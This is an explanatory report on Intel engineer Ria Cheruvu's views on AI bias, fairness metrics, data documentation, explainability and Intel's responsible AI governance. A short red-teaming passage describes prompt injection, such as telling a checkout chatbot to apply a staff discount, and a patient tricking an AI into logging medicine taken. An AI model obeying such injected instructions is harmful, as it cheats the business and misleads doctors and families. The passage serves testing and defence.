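# Ria Cheruvu on bias, fairness and responsible AI practice in industry

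## Who is Ria Cheruvu, and what does she mean by ethical AI?

Ria Cheruvu is a computer scientist who worked on artificial intelligence at the chipmaker Intel from 2018 until at least November 2024. For part of that time she was lead architect for AI ethics in one of its product groups. She focuses on how AI products can harm their users and other people they affect, and what engineers can do about it during development. Much of the coverage emphasizes that she finished high school at 11, started at Intel at 14 and held the ethics post at 16. She has discussed the subject mostly in interviews and talks, though she has also made a course for the online school Udacity and published a journal article in 2022.

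### From hardware to ethics to advocacy

Cheruvu began a computer science degree at Harvard at 11, finished it at 13 or 14, and later took a master's in data science there. Her first job at Intel was in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large artificial neural networks on examples, rather than in ethics. She recalled in *Ethics in AI* (2023), an episode of an Intel podcast, that three teams interviewed her for an internship in 2018 and she chose the one that made deep learning run well on hardware. Mashable's *Intel's 20-year-old AI ethicist, who graduated high school at 11* (2024) says Intel hired her for its ethics team, but her own answers in that interview describe the hardware team.

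By March 2021, when Intel published an interview with her, Cheruvu was lead architect for AI ethics in its Internet of Things Group, which dealt with connected devices. By June 2022 she was leading a team that developed "trustworthy AI technologies", according to *How AI can benefit education and educators* (2022), a question-and-answer piece from QS, the university rankings company. She was still lead architect for AI ethics in February 2023, when she appeared on the consultancy Metis Strategy's podcast *Ethical AI* (2023).

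Five months later, her title no longer included the word "ethics". UXL Foundation's *Ria Cheruvu AI 2023* (2023), a short biography, gives it as "AI SW Lead Architect and AI Evangelist" and mentions that she taught for Harvard and three online course companies. That October, the host of Intel's podcast introduced her as an AI software architect and generative AI evangelist. She told him that much of her focus was now on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound, and that she looked into ethical and explainable AI tools as part of her "path finding", or exploratory work.

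None of the sources found combines the two titles into "AI ethics evangelist", and the phrase would mislead because Intel paid her to evangelise for AI software.

In November 2024 she told Mashable that she was moving back towards technical architect roles. The latest evidence of her working at Intel is probably an undated episode of the 2B Bolder Podcast, *Ria Cheruvu AI Architect, ML Engineer and Data Scientist*, in which she said she had been at the company for six years. She also mentioned a recent quantum computing announcement by Google, which suggests the episode was recorded around the end of 2024 or the start of 2025. No dated source was found for her position later in 2025 or in 2026, so it is unclear whether she still works at Intel.

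### Promoting the technology and assessing it

In the software industry, an evangelist is an employee who wins developers and customers over to a technology. In October 2023, Cheruvu described her evangelist role as being "a marketer and an advocate", someone who makes short demonstrations and tutorials to help people quickly start using a model. She was then on the team for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for converting AI models to run efficiently on Intel and other chips. When Mashable asked a year later how she handled the job amid so much hype, she said, "Instead of buttering up the truth, be straightforward about it."

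The two descriptions are partly compatible. A demonstration that hides a model's faults will let down the developers who adopt it, so an honest evangelist can serve the company well. The descriptions conflict when the honest finding is that a customer should not use the product, or that the company should not sell it. An assessor has to be free to reach that conclusion and say so in public, while a marketer has little reason to look for it.

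The conflict predates Cheruvu's evangelist title. In October 2022, Intel published her longest interview on ethics. She gave it just after demonstrating Intel products on stage with the chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, and ended it by praising several of those products by name.

Cheruvu accepts that some AI is not worth developing. In the 2023 podcast, she judged a technology by whether it really contributes to solving the problem at hand and, if not, whether anyone needs it. She told Mashable that there are many areas where she feels more AI development makes no sense. When the podcast's host asked for a hard ethical problem inside Intel and how it was settled, she talked about generative AI in general, disclaimers, and documents that state what a model is for, but named no product or decision.

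She speaks much more freely about the field's failings, and her own, than about Intel. In the 2022 interview she recalled her team showing a leading image model a cat wrapped in a blanket and getting back "kite" or "burrito". She also admitted publishing research without sharing the underlying data. She may say little about Intel as much out of confidentiality as loyalty, and few employees would be more forthcoming on their employer's podcast. Still, her reticence means the interviews are good evidence of what she recommends but rather poor evidence of what Intel did.

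### Where her views are on record

Intel produced the three fullest conversations with Cheruvu, in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first two are episodes of its podcast Cyber Security Inside, which the episode notes date to 3 March 2021 (Cyber Security Inside (2021)) and 17 October 2022 (Cyber Security Inside (2022)). Both carry a disclaimer that the opinions are not necessarily the company's, but Intel's presentation of her is still promotional. The 2023 host suggested that she could be described as the "moral compass" of Intel's AI, and Intel's *Ethics in AI*, a written summary of the 2022 interview, presents her under a heading that includes the word "genius".

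The sources from outside Intel include the QS, Metis Strategy, Mashable and 2B Bolder pieces, though the host of 2B Bolder is a former Intel marketing strategist. They also include two more podcasts, one from the data software company Alteryx about connected devices over which human control is loosely defined, and ITSPmagazine's *The Machines Won't Kill Us*. These sources are independent only in that someone other than Intel asked the questions. QS and Mashable printed her answers without checking them against other evidence.

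Her exact words are sometimes uncertain. The transcript of the 2023 podcast is evidently automatic, as it turns her surname into "Chu" and OpenVINO into "Open Veno". The 2021 transcript has question marks around words the transcriber doubted. A search for the Mashable interview found only a repost on a gadget site, dated 25 November 2024.

The March 2021 interview is her earliest dated statement on AI ethics found so far. She probably gave it in 2020, since she said that she had finished her master's and become a full-time employee "this year". Earlier talks may exist. The UXL Foundation biography lists appearances at the hacker conference DEF CON, TEDx and Women in Data Science events, but recordings or texts are hard to find.

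### Ethical AI and responsible AI

Cheruvu came to ethics through security. In 2021 she mostly explained how attackers copy a model by querying it and how developers can protect personal data, and she presented ethics as the broader purpose of this work. A system that does not leak sensitive data protects its users' privacy, and when someone wants their data deleted, as European law allows, engineers need a way to remove its influence from a trained model. She called security "kind of a subset of ethics", reasoning that safety is something like a moral right.

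By October 2023, Cheruvu had defined ethical AI as the "socio technical development of AI systems", with an emphasis on implications and intentions. "Socio-technical" means that the developer considers both how the system works and what it does to people once it is in use.

An example from her 2022 interview shows why she wants to consider both intentions and implications. A company installs cameras that detect hard hats, intending to improve safety. But the same detections show when a worker is or isn't at a particular spot, so a manager could use them to police breaks. Testing how well the software recognises hard hats would not reveal this. Somebody has to ask how else the output could be used, and she said she uses the loaded word "ethics" to signal this wider context.

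Cheruvu describes responsible AI as "the internal governance, the processes and practices" that an organisation applies to its AI. In the hard hat case, the ethical AI question would be whether the cameras should reveal anyone's movements at all. Responsible AI would require someone at the company to raise that question before the sale and to answer for the outcome. But Cheruvu told the podcast's host that she uses the two terms "in overlap", which she attributed to personal bias.

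She gave Metis Strategy a different definition in February 2023, describing ethical AI as an overview of the harms of AI and how to mitigate them, together with its benefits and how "we are helping the public perceive those in an accurate manner". The second half is odd in a definition of ethics, because helping the public to see a technology's benefits is what an evangelist does, and a company could count a good deal of its marketing as ethical AI. The word "accurate" guards against this only if someone other than the seller can check the claims.

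Both definitions identify what developers should examine, but neither contains a standard of right and wrong for judging it. Intel's interviewer raised a related concern in 2022 when she asked whether the technology industry might settle on its own idea of the social good and leave out everyone who disagrees. Cheruvu acknowledged that "a lot of problems" can follow when an AI engineer starts to become a philosopher. She saw the opposite problem in rules written without engineers, some of which demand assurances that nobody can yet test. She proposed involving more disciplines, perhaps ten or more. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't provide a way to settle disagreements among them.

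Cheruvu comes closest to stating a substantive value when she talks about "human-centered AI". In 2023 she said she expected the field to move in this direction over the next five years. She explained it to Mashable as technology that empowers its users, which means people should control the data they generate and developers should not train models on data without consent. Her usual examples are robots that care for the elderly and voice assistants that help with everyday tasks.

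Given this emphasis on people, she has given little weight to fears of a machine takeover. She told QS in 2022 that AI systems "wanting" to control humans are not in our future, and she thought such talk distracts from whether the humans who build and push the technology deserve trust. She offered no argument for this forecast beyond the urgency of present problems.

### Bias, fairness and the soap dispenser

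Of those present problems, she returns most often to bias, and readers need a few basic terms to follow her. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called its training data. In supervised learning, the most common method, each example has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Developers adjust the model until its answers match the labels, then hope it does as well on photographs that were not in the training data.

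Bias here means a systematic error or skew that puts some people at a disadvantage. It can arise when the training data contain few examples of a group, so the model has little to learn from. It can also enter with the labels, which Cheruvu calls label bias. She stressed in 2022 that this can happen even when a developer starts with unbiased data, because people annotate the examples and then clean them up. A data scientist who discards a record because it does not fit their picture of the world may be removing the people the model most needed examples of.

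Protected attributes are traits, such as sex and race, on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. A model can still infer these traits after they are deleted from the data, because other details can act as proxies for them. Cheruvu gives handwriting as an example.

She illustrates this with an example that, as she pointed out, involves no AI. Some automatic soap dispensers release soap for light-skinned hands but not for dark-skinned ones. She attributed the failure to the way the device used light. A sensor that waits for a certain amount of light to bounce back from a hand would fail this way if its makers had set the threshold using only pale hands. No training data or labels were involved, and the makers could have left darker-skinned people out of testing without meaning any harm.

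A single overall score can hide such a fault. Suppose a maker tests a dispenser on 90 people with light skin and 10 with dark skin, and it works for everyone in the first group and no one in the second. The overall success rate is 90 per cent, which the maker might accept, but the rate is 100 per cent for light skin and zero for dark skin. A fairness metric is a number that compares groups in this way, here a gap of 100 percentage points. Fairness itself is harder to define, because a system can treat groups alike on one measure and unequally on another. Cheruvu noted that tuning a model to do well on one fairness metric can worsen another.

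She thinks the dispenser's makers should have caught the fault during design and development by testing it on different groups of people. But she raised the example when asked about continual learning, in which a model keeps changing after release, so testing it before sale is not enough. A robot waiter may score very well on its developers' measures and still bump into tables. Diners can see that immediately, but they may never notice that it serves some customers worse than others. Its makers cannot keep stopping it for a full examination, so she wants a numerical measure they can monitor while it works. She called putting ethics into such measures "very challenging".

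## How does she say bias should be found and reduced?

Cheruvu set out her method most fully in Ethical AI, a course that the online school Udacity launched in December 2022. Developers following it identify the harms a system could do, measure them, try to reduce them, and then document the results. The public course material explains the order of these steps but little about how to carry them out. Most of her reasoning and nearly all of her doubts appear in the interview she gave Intel two months earlier.

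### The course and its project

Udacity's *Ethical AI course launch* describes a month-long course that takes about five hours a week and is for people who can already write Python and build a simple predictive model. In the syllabus, the third lesson covers types of bias and harm, and the metrics for measuring them. The fourth compares ways to reduce bias, and the fifth covers regulation, auditing and how to explain a model's outputs.

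Students finish with a project called "AI Ethics for Budget Prediction". They design a model that predicts a budget, measure its bias and apply a technique to reduce it. They then write a model card, a short document that describes the model's purpose, test results and limits. For this project, the card must also cover the business consequences.

Udacity tells students to install Anaconda, a bundle of Python software, but its descriptions of the project don't name a dataset, fairness metric or fairness toolkit. E-Student's *Udacity Ethical AI Course Review* (2024), on a site that may earn commission from its links, reports that students use AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit from IBM. This is plausible because the toolkit can both measure and reduce bias. LF AI, the Linux Foundation group to which IBM moved the toolkit in July 2020, says it includes ten algorithms for reducing bias. But no official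 page or public code repository found so far confirms that students use it, and the project's data and metrics remain unknown.

Udacity describes the measuring step as "harm quantification by measuring bias and fairness". This is narrower than Cheruvu's own idea of ethics, because a system can harm every group equally. If the budget model encouraged everyone to overspend by the same amount, comparing groups would not reveal the problem. Her hard-hat cameras could also track all workers equally. Students therefore need to list possible harms before choosing a metric, and some harms will need a different kind of test.

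### Where bias enters the data

Cheruvu traces much of the bias to routine work developers do before training a model, such as annotating data, removing outliers and clearing out missing values. She gave no worked example, but household budget data can illustrate the problem. Annotators sorting spending into "essential" and "optional" might mark money sent to relatives abroad as optional because their own relatives don't depend on it. A developer might then delete households with very uneven incomes as outliers, and lose many seasonal workers. Dropping every record without an employer's name would remove many of the self-employed.

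Cheruvu links all of these steps to label bias, though researchers often use that term only for wrong labels and speak of selection bias when people are missing from the data. The distinction matters for testing because collecting more records can fix a shortage of seasonal workers in the test data, but not wrong labels. If the new records have the same kind of label, the developer will still be checking the model against the annotators' mistakes.

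Deleting a protected attribute doesn't remove bias either, because other data can act as a proxy for it. In the Northeast Big Data Innovation Hub's *NSDC Data Science Project*, students build a "race-blind" model to predict whether defendants will reoffend, then audit it and find that bias remains. Cheruvu gave handwriting as her own example of a proxy when discussing artificially generated data. A developer who generates handwriting samples may unknowingly decide whose writing the model will learn to read.

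### Turning observations into numbers

Cheruvu said she hopes to bring ethical AI "from qualitative to quantitative". The qualitative part is watching what a system does, which she called "qualitative behavior analysis", a term she made up on the spot. Someone who watches her robot waiter hit tables still has to find out whether the model has got worse or a sensor is damaged. Once they know what to count, they can compare versions of the robot and set a level at which someone must step in. She would start by breaking ethics into elements such as fairness, and doesn't propose a single score for it.

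Three common fairness metrics compare how often a model gives two groups, A and B, a favourable outcome such as a loan. Below, "qualified" means the applicant would repay.

- **Statistical parity difference** is B's approval rate minus A's: P(approved | B) − P(approved | A). Zero means that the rates are equal.
- **Disparate impact ratio** is B's approval rate divided by A's: P(approved | B) / P(approved | A). One means that the rates are equal. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.
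- **Equalized odds** holds when the model approves the same share of qualified people in both groups, and also the same share of unqualified people. In symbols, P(approved | qualified, A) = P(approved | qualified, B), and likewise for the unqualified.

The medical spending tutorial for AI Fairness 360 uses the first two, along with a measure of how far a model departs from the third. All of these metrics apply to yes-or-no outcomes, but a predicted budget is an amount, so it has to be converted first. A student could do this by counting budgets above some threshold as the favourable outcome. Choosing which side is favourable involves an ethical judgement, because a high predicted budget might help a person who wants credit but hurt one who is about to receive a sales pitch.

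### Why the metrics conflict

Cheruvu warns that optimising one fairness metric may worsen another. A worked example, using illustrative numbers that are not hers, can test this. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 in A and 30 in B are qualified. In both groups, a model approves 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 30 per cent of unqualified ones.

In group A it approves 48 qualified and 12 unqualified people, or 60 per cent of the group. In group B it approves 24 qualified and 21 unqualified people, or 45 per cent. Equalized odds holds exactly, but the statistical parity difference is −15 percentage points and the disparate impact ratio is 0.75, below the regulators' warning level.

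If the developer now raises B's approval rate to 60 per cent, 15 more people in B must be approved. Only six qualified people in B have not been approved, so at least nine of the 15 must be unqualified. The approval rate for unqualified people in B then rises to at least 43 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in A, so equalized odds no longer holds.

The developer might instead want approvals to be equally reliable in both groups. In A, 80 per cent of approved applicants are qualified, but in B only 53 per cent are (24 of 45). The developer can raise B's figure to 80 per cent by still approving the 24 qualified applicants but cutting the unqualified approvals from 21 to six. B's approval rate then drops to 30 per cent, half of A's.

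| Group and aim | Qualified approved | Unqualified approved | Approval rate | Approved who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 60% | 80% |
| B, same error rates as A | 24 of 30 (80%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 45% | 53% |
| B, same approval rate as A | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 70 (43%) | 60% | 50% |
| B, same reliability as A | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6 of 70 (9%) | 30% | 80% |

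More careful tuning can't remove the first conflict. When the groups have equal error rates, the gap in their approval rates equals the difference in their shares of qualified people multiplied by the difference between the model's approval rates for qualified and unqualified people, which here is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The gap closes only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the model approves unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which would make the model useless.

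Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved the conflict between reliability and error rates in a study of scores that predict reoffending. Let p be the share of a group who are qualified, r the share of approved people who are qualified, and t the share of qualified people the model approves. The share of unqualified people it approves must then be

p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × t.

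With r and t both at 0.8, this gives 0.30 for group A and about 0.09 for group B, as in the table. If p differs between the groups, an imperfect model cannot have the same reliability and the same error rates in both.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), proves a similar result for models that give probabilities. It considers three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that in each group, 70 per cent of the people given a 70 per cent chance of repaying do repay. People who repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups repay at the same rate.

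Cheruvu's warning is therefore correct, but it is too mild for these combinations, because no amount of care will prevent the conflict. But many metrics don't conflict. The statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio indicate equality under the same conditions, and better data about group B might reduce both kinds of error for that group at once.

Mathematics alone can't settle which fairness metric a developer should choose. A lesson from the University of Washington uses the example of a college that admits circles and squares. Circles have done better in the past, partly because they were better prepared and because of how teachers graded them. Equal admission rates would make the model less accurate on the historical data, but a college that doesn't want the future to resemble the past may accept this. The lesson also suggests that random selection may be the fairest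 option if everyone could succeed given time and support.

The choice also depends on how far the developer trusts the labels, so Cheruvu's worry about annotation applies here too. If annotators had wrongly marked 30 qualified people in group B as unqualified, the two groups would in fact be equally qualified, with 60 qualified people each. If the model approved 30 per cent of the mislabelled people, as it does others with that label, it would approve 33 of B's 60 qualified applicants, or 55 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in A. The model would still satisfy equalized odds when calculated from the faulty labels, so the gap in approval rates between the groups would be a better sign of the problem.

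### Reducing bias in the data

Data augmentation is the simplest remedy Cheruvu discussed. Developers alter existing examples, such as by flipping, rotating or resizing images, and add the results to the dataset. Cheruvu said they usually do this to get a bigger dataset and a more accurate model, correcting her interviewer, who had assumed the purpose was to represent more kinds of people. Cheruvu called its use for ethical AI a "nascent space".

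She judges an altered example mainly by whether it makes sense as something the model would encounter in the real world. Rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn, for example, produces a 9 that is still labelled 6. Augmentation also doesn't add new people to the data. Rotating each of ten photographs of dark-skinned hands in 20 ways only produces more images of the same few hands.

For text, she described a tool that automatically replaces gendered words with neutral ones and reports what it changed. She liked that a data scientist could use it directly, but called it a "poor example" on its own and asked how anyone would know what effect such a quick fix had on the system. For instance, a job reference that says "they" instead of "she" can still reveal the candidate's gender by mentioning a women's college or maternity leave. Her answer was to start small and build up, which is reasonable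 only if the developer measures the finished model again after each change.

Neutral wording can also remove a difference that matters. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan, Daniel Ho and colleagues tested ten language models on 16,000 questions across eight scenarios to see whether the models distinguish between groups when they should. US military draft law, for instance, treats men and women differently. They found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at drawing such distinctions. A developer who checked only whether a model treated all groups identically would count this as an improvement.

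Cheruvu's question about realism is more pressing for synthetic data, which a program generates, especially when the examples involve race or gender. Her interviewer suggested disclosing what percentage of a dataset is synthetic. Cheruvu agreed and wanted the same disclosure for test data, along with a record of where the data came from and more information about the algorithm. She pointed out that such details can also help an attacker.

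A useful disclosure would give the percentage of synthetic data for each group, because a single overall figure would not be enough. For example, a dataset of 1,000 records might have 900 from real members of group A and 100 describing group B, 80 of them generated by a program. Only 8 per cent of the dataset would be synthetic, but 80 per cent of the records about B would be. The breakdown matters even more for test data, because a model can do well on generated examples of B by reproducing the generator's errors about them.

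Reweighing leaves the examples alone and changes how much each one counts in training. AI Fairness 360 includes it, though no source confirms that Cheruvu's course teaches it. As Manning, a publisher of programming projects, explains, the developer calculates weights that make the training data free of discrimination on a chosen protected attribute. The credit-scoring tutorial for AI Fairness 360 does this for German loan data, with age as the attribute. The formula is

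w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome).

The numerator is how common a combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the loan illustration, each group makes up half of the 200 applicants, and 45 per cent of all applicants are qualified. Qualified members of A make up 30 per cent of the total, so their weight is 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.75. The same calculation gives 1.5 for qualified members of B, 1.375 for unqualified members of A and about 0.786 for unqualified members of B. With these weights, the 60 qualified people in A count as 45, as do the 30 in B, and the unqualified people in each group count as 55.

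Reweighing balances the training data by design, so a metric calculated on them is not evidence about the model. New applicants have no weights, and if 60 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B are still qualified, a model with the error rates used above will still approve 60 per cent of A and 45 per cent of B. The developer has to test the trained model on new people. Reweighing also removes the link between group and outcome in the training data, which is sensible if the link comes from biased labels but harder to defend if the labels are accurate and the loans would leave people with debts they can't repay.

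Cheruvu wanted several teams to challenge this work, because each fix tends to create a problem that needs another fix. Developers who lack data try augmenting what they have, then turn to synthetic data if that doesn't work well enough, and each step adds assumptions that someone has to check.

### Testing before and after release

With the soap dispenser in mind, Cheruvu wants tests on different groups before release. These tests work only if the groups are large enough. In the loan illustration, with 100 people in each group, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points at the 95 per cent confidence level. With ten people in group B, the margin would be about 32 points, and the developer could not tell the gap from chance. Small groups are the hardest to test, and they are also the ones developers are most likely to have left out of the training data.

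A model that seems unbiased in one test may show bias in a different setting. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models from several companies to screen job candidates. Telling the models to avoid bias, which earlier studies had suggested was enough, stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

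They then found the patterns in the models' internal calculations that were associated with race and sex, and neutralised them. This usually brought the difference below 1 per cent, and always below 2.5 per cent. They had found the patterns using a simple synthetic dataset, so a remedy developed with synthetic data can work in more realistic cases. The models are no longer the latest, but the experiment is good evidence that developers should test a mitigation under the conditions their customers will use it in.

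Systems that keep learning after release are harder to check. Cheruvu explained that developers have the "ground truth", or known right answers, during development but usually not after release, so people have to review the outputs and mark them as right or wrong. She also mentioned catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it takes in new information. If a robot's recent customers nearly all came from one group, it could get worse at serving another without anyone changing its design.

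This limits which fairness metrics a company can run live. Equalized odds requires knowing who was really qualified. Statistical parity requires only the decisions and each person's group, so it is easier to monitor, but the company learns less from it about whether the decisions were right. The company can't compute even statistical parity if it doesn't record people's race or sex, which it may avoid doing to protect their privacy.

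Lending is also difficult because a lender sees whether approved borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model that keeps training on its own approvals may never correct its errors about group B. Coursesity, a course directory whose syllabus matches Cheruvu's lesson for lesson, lists identifying bias through such feedback loops as a skill students should gain.

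Developers who can't keep pausing a learning system could periodically save a copy of the model and test it on a fixed set of labelled examples from every group while the original keeps running. This would show whether the model had forgotten things it learned earlier, but it would miss changes in the customers, so people would still have to review a sample of live decisions and add new cases to the test.

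## What does she say a company should do?

Cheruvu wants companies to start ethical checks before they train a model and continue them after they sell the product. She gave this advice in answers to separate interview questions, mainly in 2022 and 2023, and the order of the steps below is this report's. One of her examples, camera systems that manage shop queues or automate the checkout, illustrates the steps. On Intel's podcast in 2023, she said such products make sense, but asked how to "keep it from proliferating otherwise".

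### Deciding what to build

The team would first apply her test of whether the technology helps solve the problem. A manager who knows that queues form every weekday at half past five can open another till without buying cameras. If queues are unpredictable, a live count of shoppers might help.

Cheruvu says the organisation should next carry out what she calls an internal governance assessment. This covers where it uses AI, how it ships AI to others, how it plans to market the product, and how it will manage the changes that follow. Marketing is easy to overlook. For example, engineers may build a camera to count shoppers, and the sales team may then advertise it as a way to time cashiers.

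The team then matches the strictness of its controls to the harm each use could do. Cheruvu put healthcare and surveillance at the high end of risk and content creation lower. Counting people is fairly harmless, but recognising individual shoppers or timing cashiers is surveillance, so the team should rate each use separately, even when the camera is the same. The team can also reduce some of the risk through design. Cheruvu noted that processing data on a local device can avoid sending it to the cloud. A camera that sends out only a head count, such as 14, and keeps no images is much harder to turn into a tool for watching staff.

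### Recording the data and the model

Cheruvu wants developers to know where their training data came from, limit themselves to data they can use responsibly, and track it over time. For the checkout, that means recording which shops supplied the images, who labelled or altered them, and what shoppers agreed to.

She told Intel in 2022 that this depends on not releasing models trained on huge datasets that are "all mangled together". Taken literally, her condition would rule out many of the best-known image and text generators, because their makers trained them on material from across the web. She didn't say what a company should do with a model that doesn't meet the condition. A year later, she was helping developers run generative models on Intel's toolkit.

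Model cards are among her favourite technical tools. For her, a card should make clear the model's intention, its core assumptions, how people developed it, and what they will use it for. The format comes from a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others, which, as the chipmaker NVIDIA explains on its developer blog, aimed to make model development more transparent and accountable. A card for the checkout might include these entries, with invented figures:

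| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Details | Version 3, with the supplier's name and a contact for complaints |
| Intended use | Identifying loose fruit and vegetables on the scale |
| Out-of-scope uses | Identifying shoppers, estimating their age, timing cashiers |
| Training data | Photographs from 12 shops, all with bright indoor lighting |
| Test results | 97% of items correct overall: 98% with a light-skinned hand in view, 91% with a dark-skinned hand |
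| Caveats | Not tested on produce in paper bags |

The test results matter most here because, as with the soap dispenser, the overall figure hides a gap between groups. The out-of-scope entry is a partial answer to Cheruvu's question about proliferation. An honest buyer can use it as a warning and the supplier can put it in a contract, but a shop that wants to time its cashiers can ignore the entry.

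### Explaining the outputs

Cheruvu said she had led a team that developed an explainability tool, apparently for OpenVINO. The tool included saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's answer.

Intel's *Responsible AI*, an undated web page, lists a toolkit for one kind of saliency map, called class activation mapping, though it is unclear whether this was her team's. An image model turns a photograph into several grids of numbers, each showing how strongly some learned feature, such as a curved yellow edge, appears in each part of the picture. The model also has a weight for how much each feature counts towards each possible answer. The map's value for answer c at position (x, y) is

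M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k,c × f_k(x, y),

where f_k is the strength of feature k at that position and w_k,c is its weight. Suppose that in one square of the picture the "yellow edge" feature has strength 3 and a weight of 2 for "banana", and a "round outline" feature has strength 1 and a weight of −1. The square's value is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Squares with high values appear bright.

If the map for a correctly identified lemon is brightest over the shopper's hand, the model may have learned to rely on the hand instead of the lemon, perhaps because one employee held all the lemons in the training photographs. The map can't show whether the model is responding to the hand's colour, its shape or its position. To find out, the team would have to change one of these at a time and run the model again.

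Some maps are also unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer, Michael Muelly and colleagues replaced models' learned weights with random ones. Some methods still produced much the same map, so their maps could not have reflected what the model had learned. Other methods passed this test, including a close relative of class activation mapping.

A shopper wrongly stopped at the checkout needs a different explanation, such as "the scale recorded 400 grams more than you scanned". Cheruvu recognises this need and wants users to get something like a small manual on what a system does and where it typically fails. She also wants a kiosk that takes voice commands to tell people how it will use their words, preferably on the spot rather than on a website.

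### Attacking it and listening to users

In red teaming, testers give a system the inputs an adversary would. Cheruvu mentioned prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text that a language model reads. If the checkout had a chatbot, a tester might tell it to apply the staff discount. Another tester might put steak on the scale and select onions. She would also use red teaming to look for bias, for instance by checking whether the theft alarm goes off more often for some groups than for others who behave the same way. She acknowledged that the computing power this takes is "another story".

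A red team that considered only malicious people would miss others who might fool a system. Cheruvu gave the example of a patient who tricks an AI system into recording that they took their medicine, so that their doctor and family will believe it.

The last step is to collect feedback after release. In Cheruvu's most detailed example, developers tell Intel whether its toolkit is hard to use. This feedback is useful, but it comes from customers. Shoppers and cashiers didn't choose the cameras and may have no contact with the supplier, so the team would need to ask them directly.

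### Intel's own review process

Asked on Intel's podcast how the company got engineers to follow an ethical framework, Cheruvu pointed to internal "guardrails" under her mentor, Lama Nachman. Nachman directed a research lab at Intel and led its responsible AI programme. In *How Intel is Refining Its Approach to Responsible AI* (April 2024), Nachman said the programme began in 2017.

Intel's central body is the Responsible AI Advisory Council. In *Responsibly Harnessing the Power of AI* (September 2022), Nachman says the council reviews projects throughout development using an "ethical impact assessment". The assessment covered six areas: human rights; human oversight; explainability; security, safety and reliability; privacy; and equity and inclusion. Intel added a seventh, protection of the environment, in late 2023. Council members also train and advise the development teams.

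Intel's *Responsible AI Principles* asks developers to "strive to" disclose recommended uses, potential harms, training sets and the results of bias testing. This is close to Cheruvu's model card, but disclosure is a goal, not a condition of release. On its main responsible AI page, Intel also commits to restricting or ending business with a partner if it learns that Intel products are being used to violate human rights. For the checkout, this commitment would apply only after the misuse had begun and someone had reported it.

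The council still existed in 2026, at least on paper. In its *Corporate Responsibility Report 2025-26*, Intel described the council as considering risks under seven principles and said it was updating its processes to comply with the EU AI Act. Intel had also built a library for safety-testing the fine-tuned models it releases on OpenVINO, the toolkit Cheruvu promoted.

Intel's emphasis had shifted slightly. A year earlier, it had said it was "scaling" its governance to deal with a growing number of projects, and now it said it was "streamlining" that governance. "Inclusive AI" was no longer a pillar of the strategy, though Intel still had programmes to teach AI skills. Both annual reports list the principle "promote inclusion", while the web page still has "promote equity and inclusion".

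Intel was also shrinking. Millward (2026), in *Intel Confirms Data Center Group Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Results*, put its workforce at about 85,100 at the end of 2025, down 22 per cent in a year. By November 2026, Shilov (2026), in *Intel continues layoffs with cuts to its IT department*, counted 27,800 fewer staff under Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025. These are company-wide totals, so they don't show whether the council lost people. It is also unclear whether Nachman still runs it. The latest evidence that can be roughly dated is from around the end of 2024, when Cheruvu told the 2B Bolder Podcast that Nachman led Intel's responsible AI efforts.

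None of these documents mentions how many projects the council has reviewed, changed or rejected, or whether it can block a launch. The outside firm that checked figures in the 2024-25 report looked only at environmental, safety, supplier and diversity data, so it did not review Intel's account of its AI governance.

### Risk tiers and the EU AI Act

In October 2022, Cheruvu praised the European Commission's proposed AI law for sorting systems by use, though she thought it needed to define general-purpose AI better. The European Union adopted the law in 2024, with separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. It mostly matches how she ranked her examples.

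| Her example | Her view in 2022 | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Constrain "very much" | High-risk if the system screens or evaluates applicants |
| Education | Constrain "very much" | High-risk if it decides admissions, assesses learning or monitors exams |
| Games and photo filters | Little constraint | Usually no special duties, though companies must disclose deepfakes |
| Healthcare chatbots | Obligations suited to their own risks | Must disclose that they are AI; high-risk if they are medical devices that need outside assessment |

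High-risk systems need risk management, data governance, technical documentation, activity logs and human oversight. Cheruvu's steps would prepare a company for much of this. These requirements probably wouldn't apply to the queue cameras if they only counted people, but a system intended to monitor and evaluate cashiers' performance would be high-risk.

The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025, including one on inferring the emotions of workers or students, except for medical or safety reasons. Duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 for the duties on hiring and education systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A company that sells hiring software has to check which date is in force, because the duties already apply unless the postponement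 was adopted, in which case it has another year.

The delay was proposed partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. This supports Cheruvu's complaint about rules that nobody can yet test. Colleagues had told her of one regulation for which "we don't even have the testing infrastructure". She didn't name it, but the Commission's 2021 proposal, for example, required the data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which nobody could verify for a large dataset. The final Act added "to the best extent possible" to this requirement.

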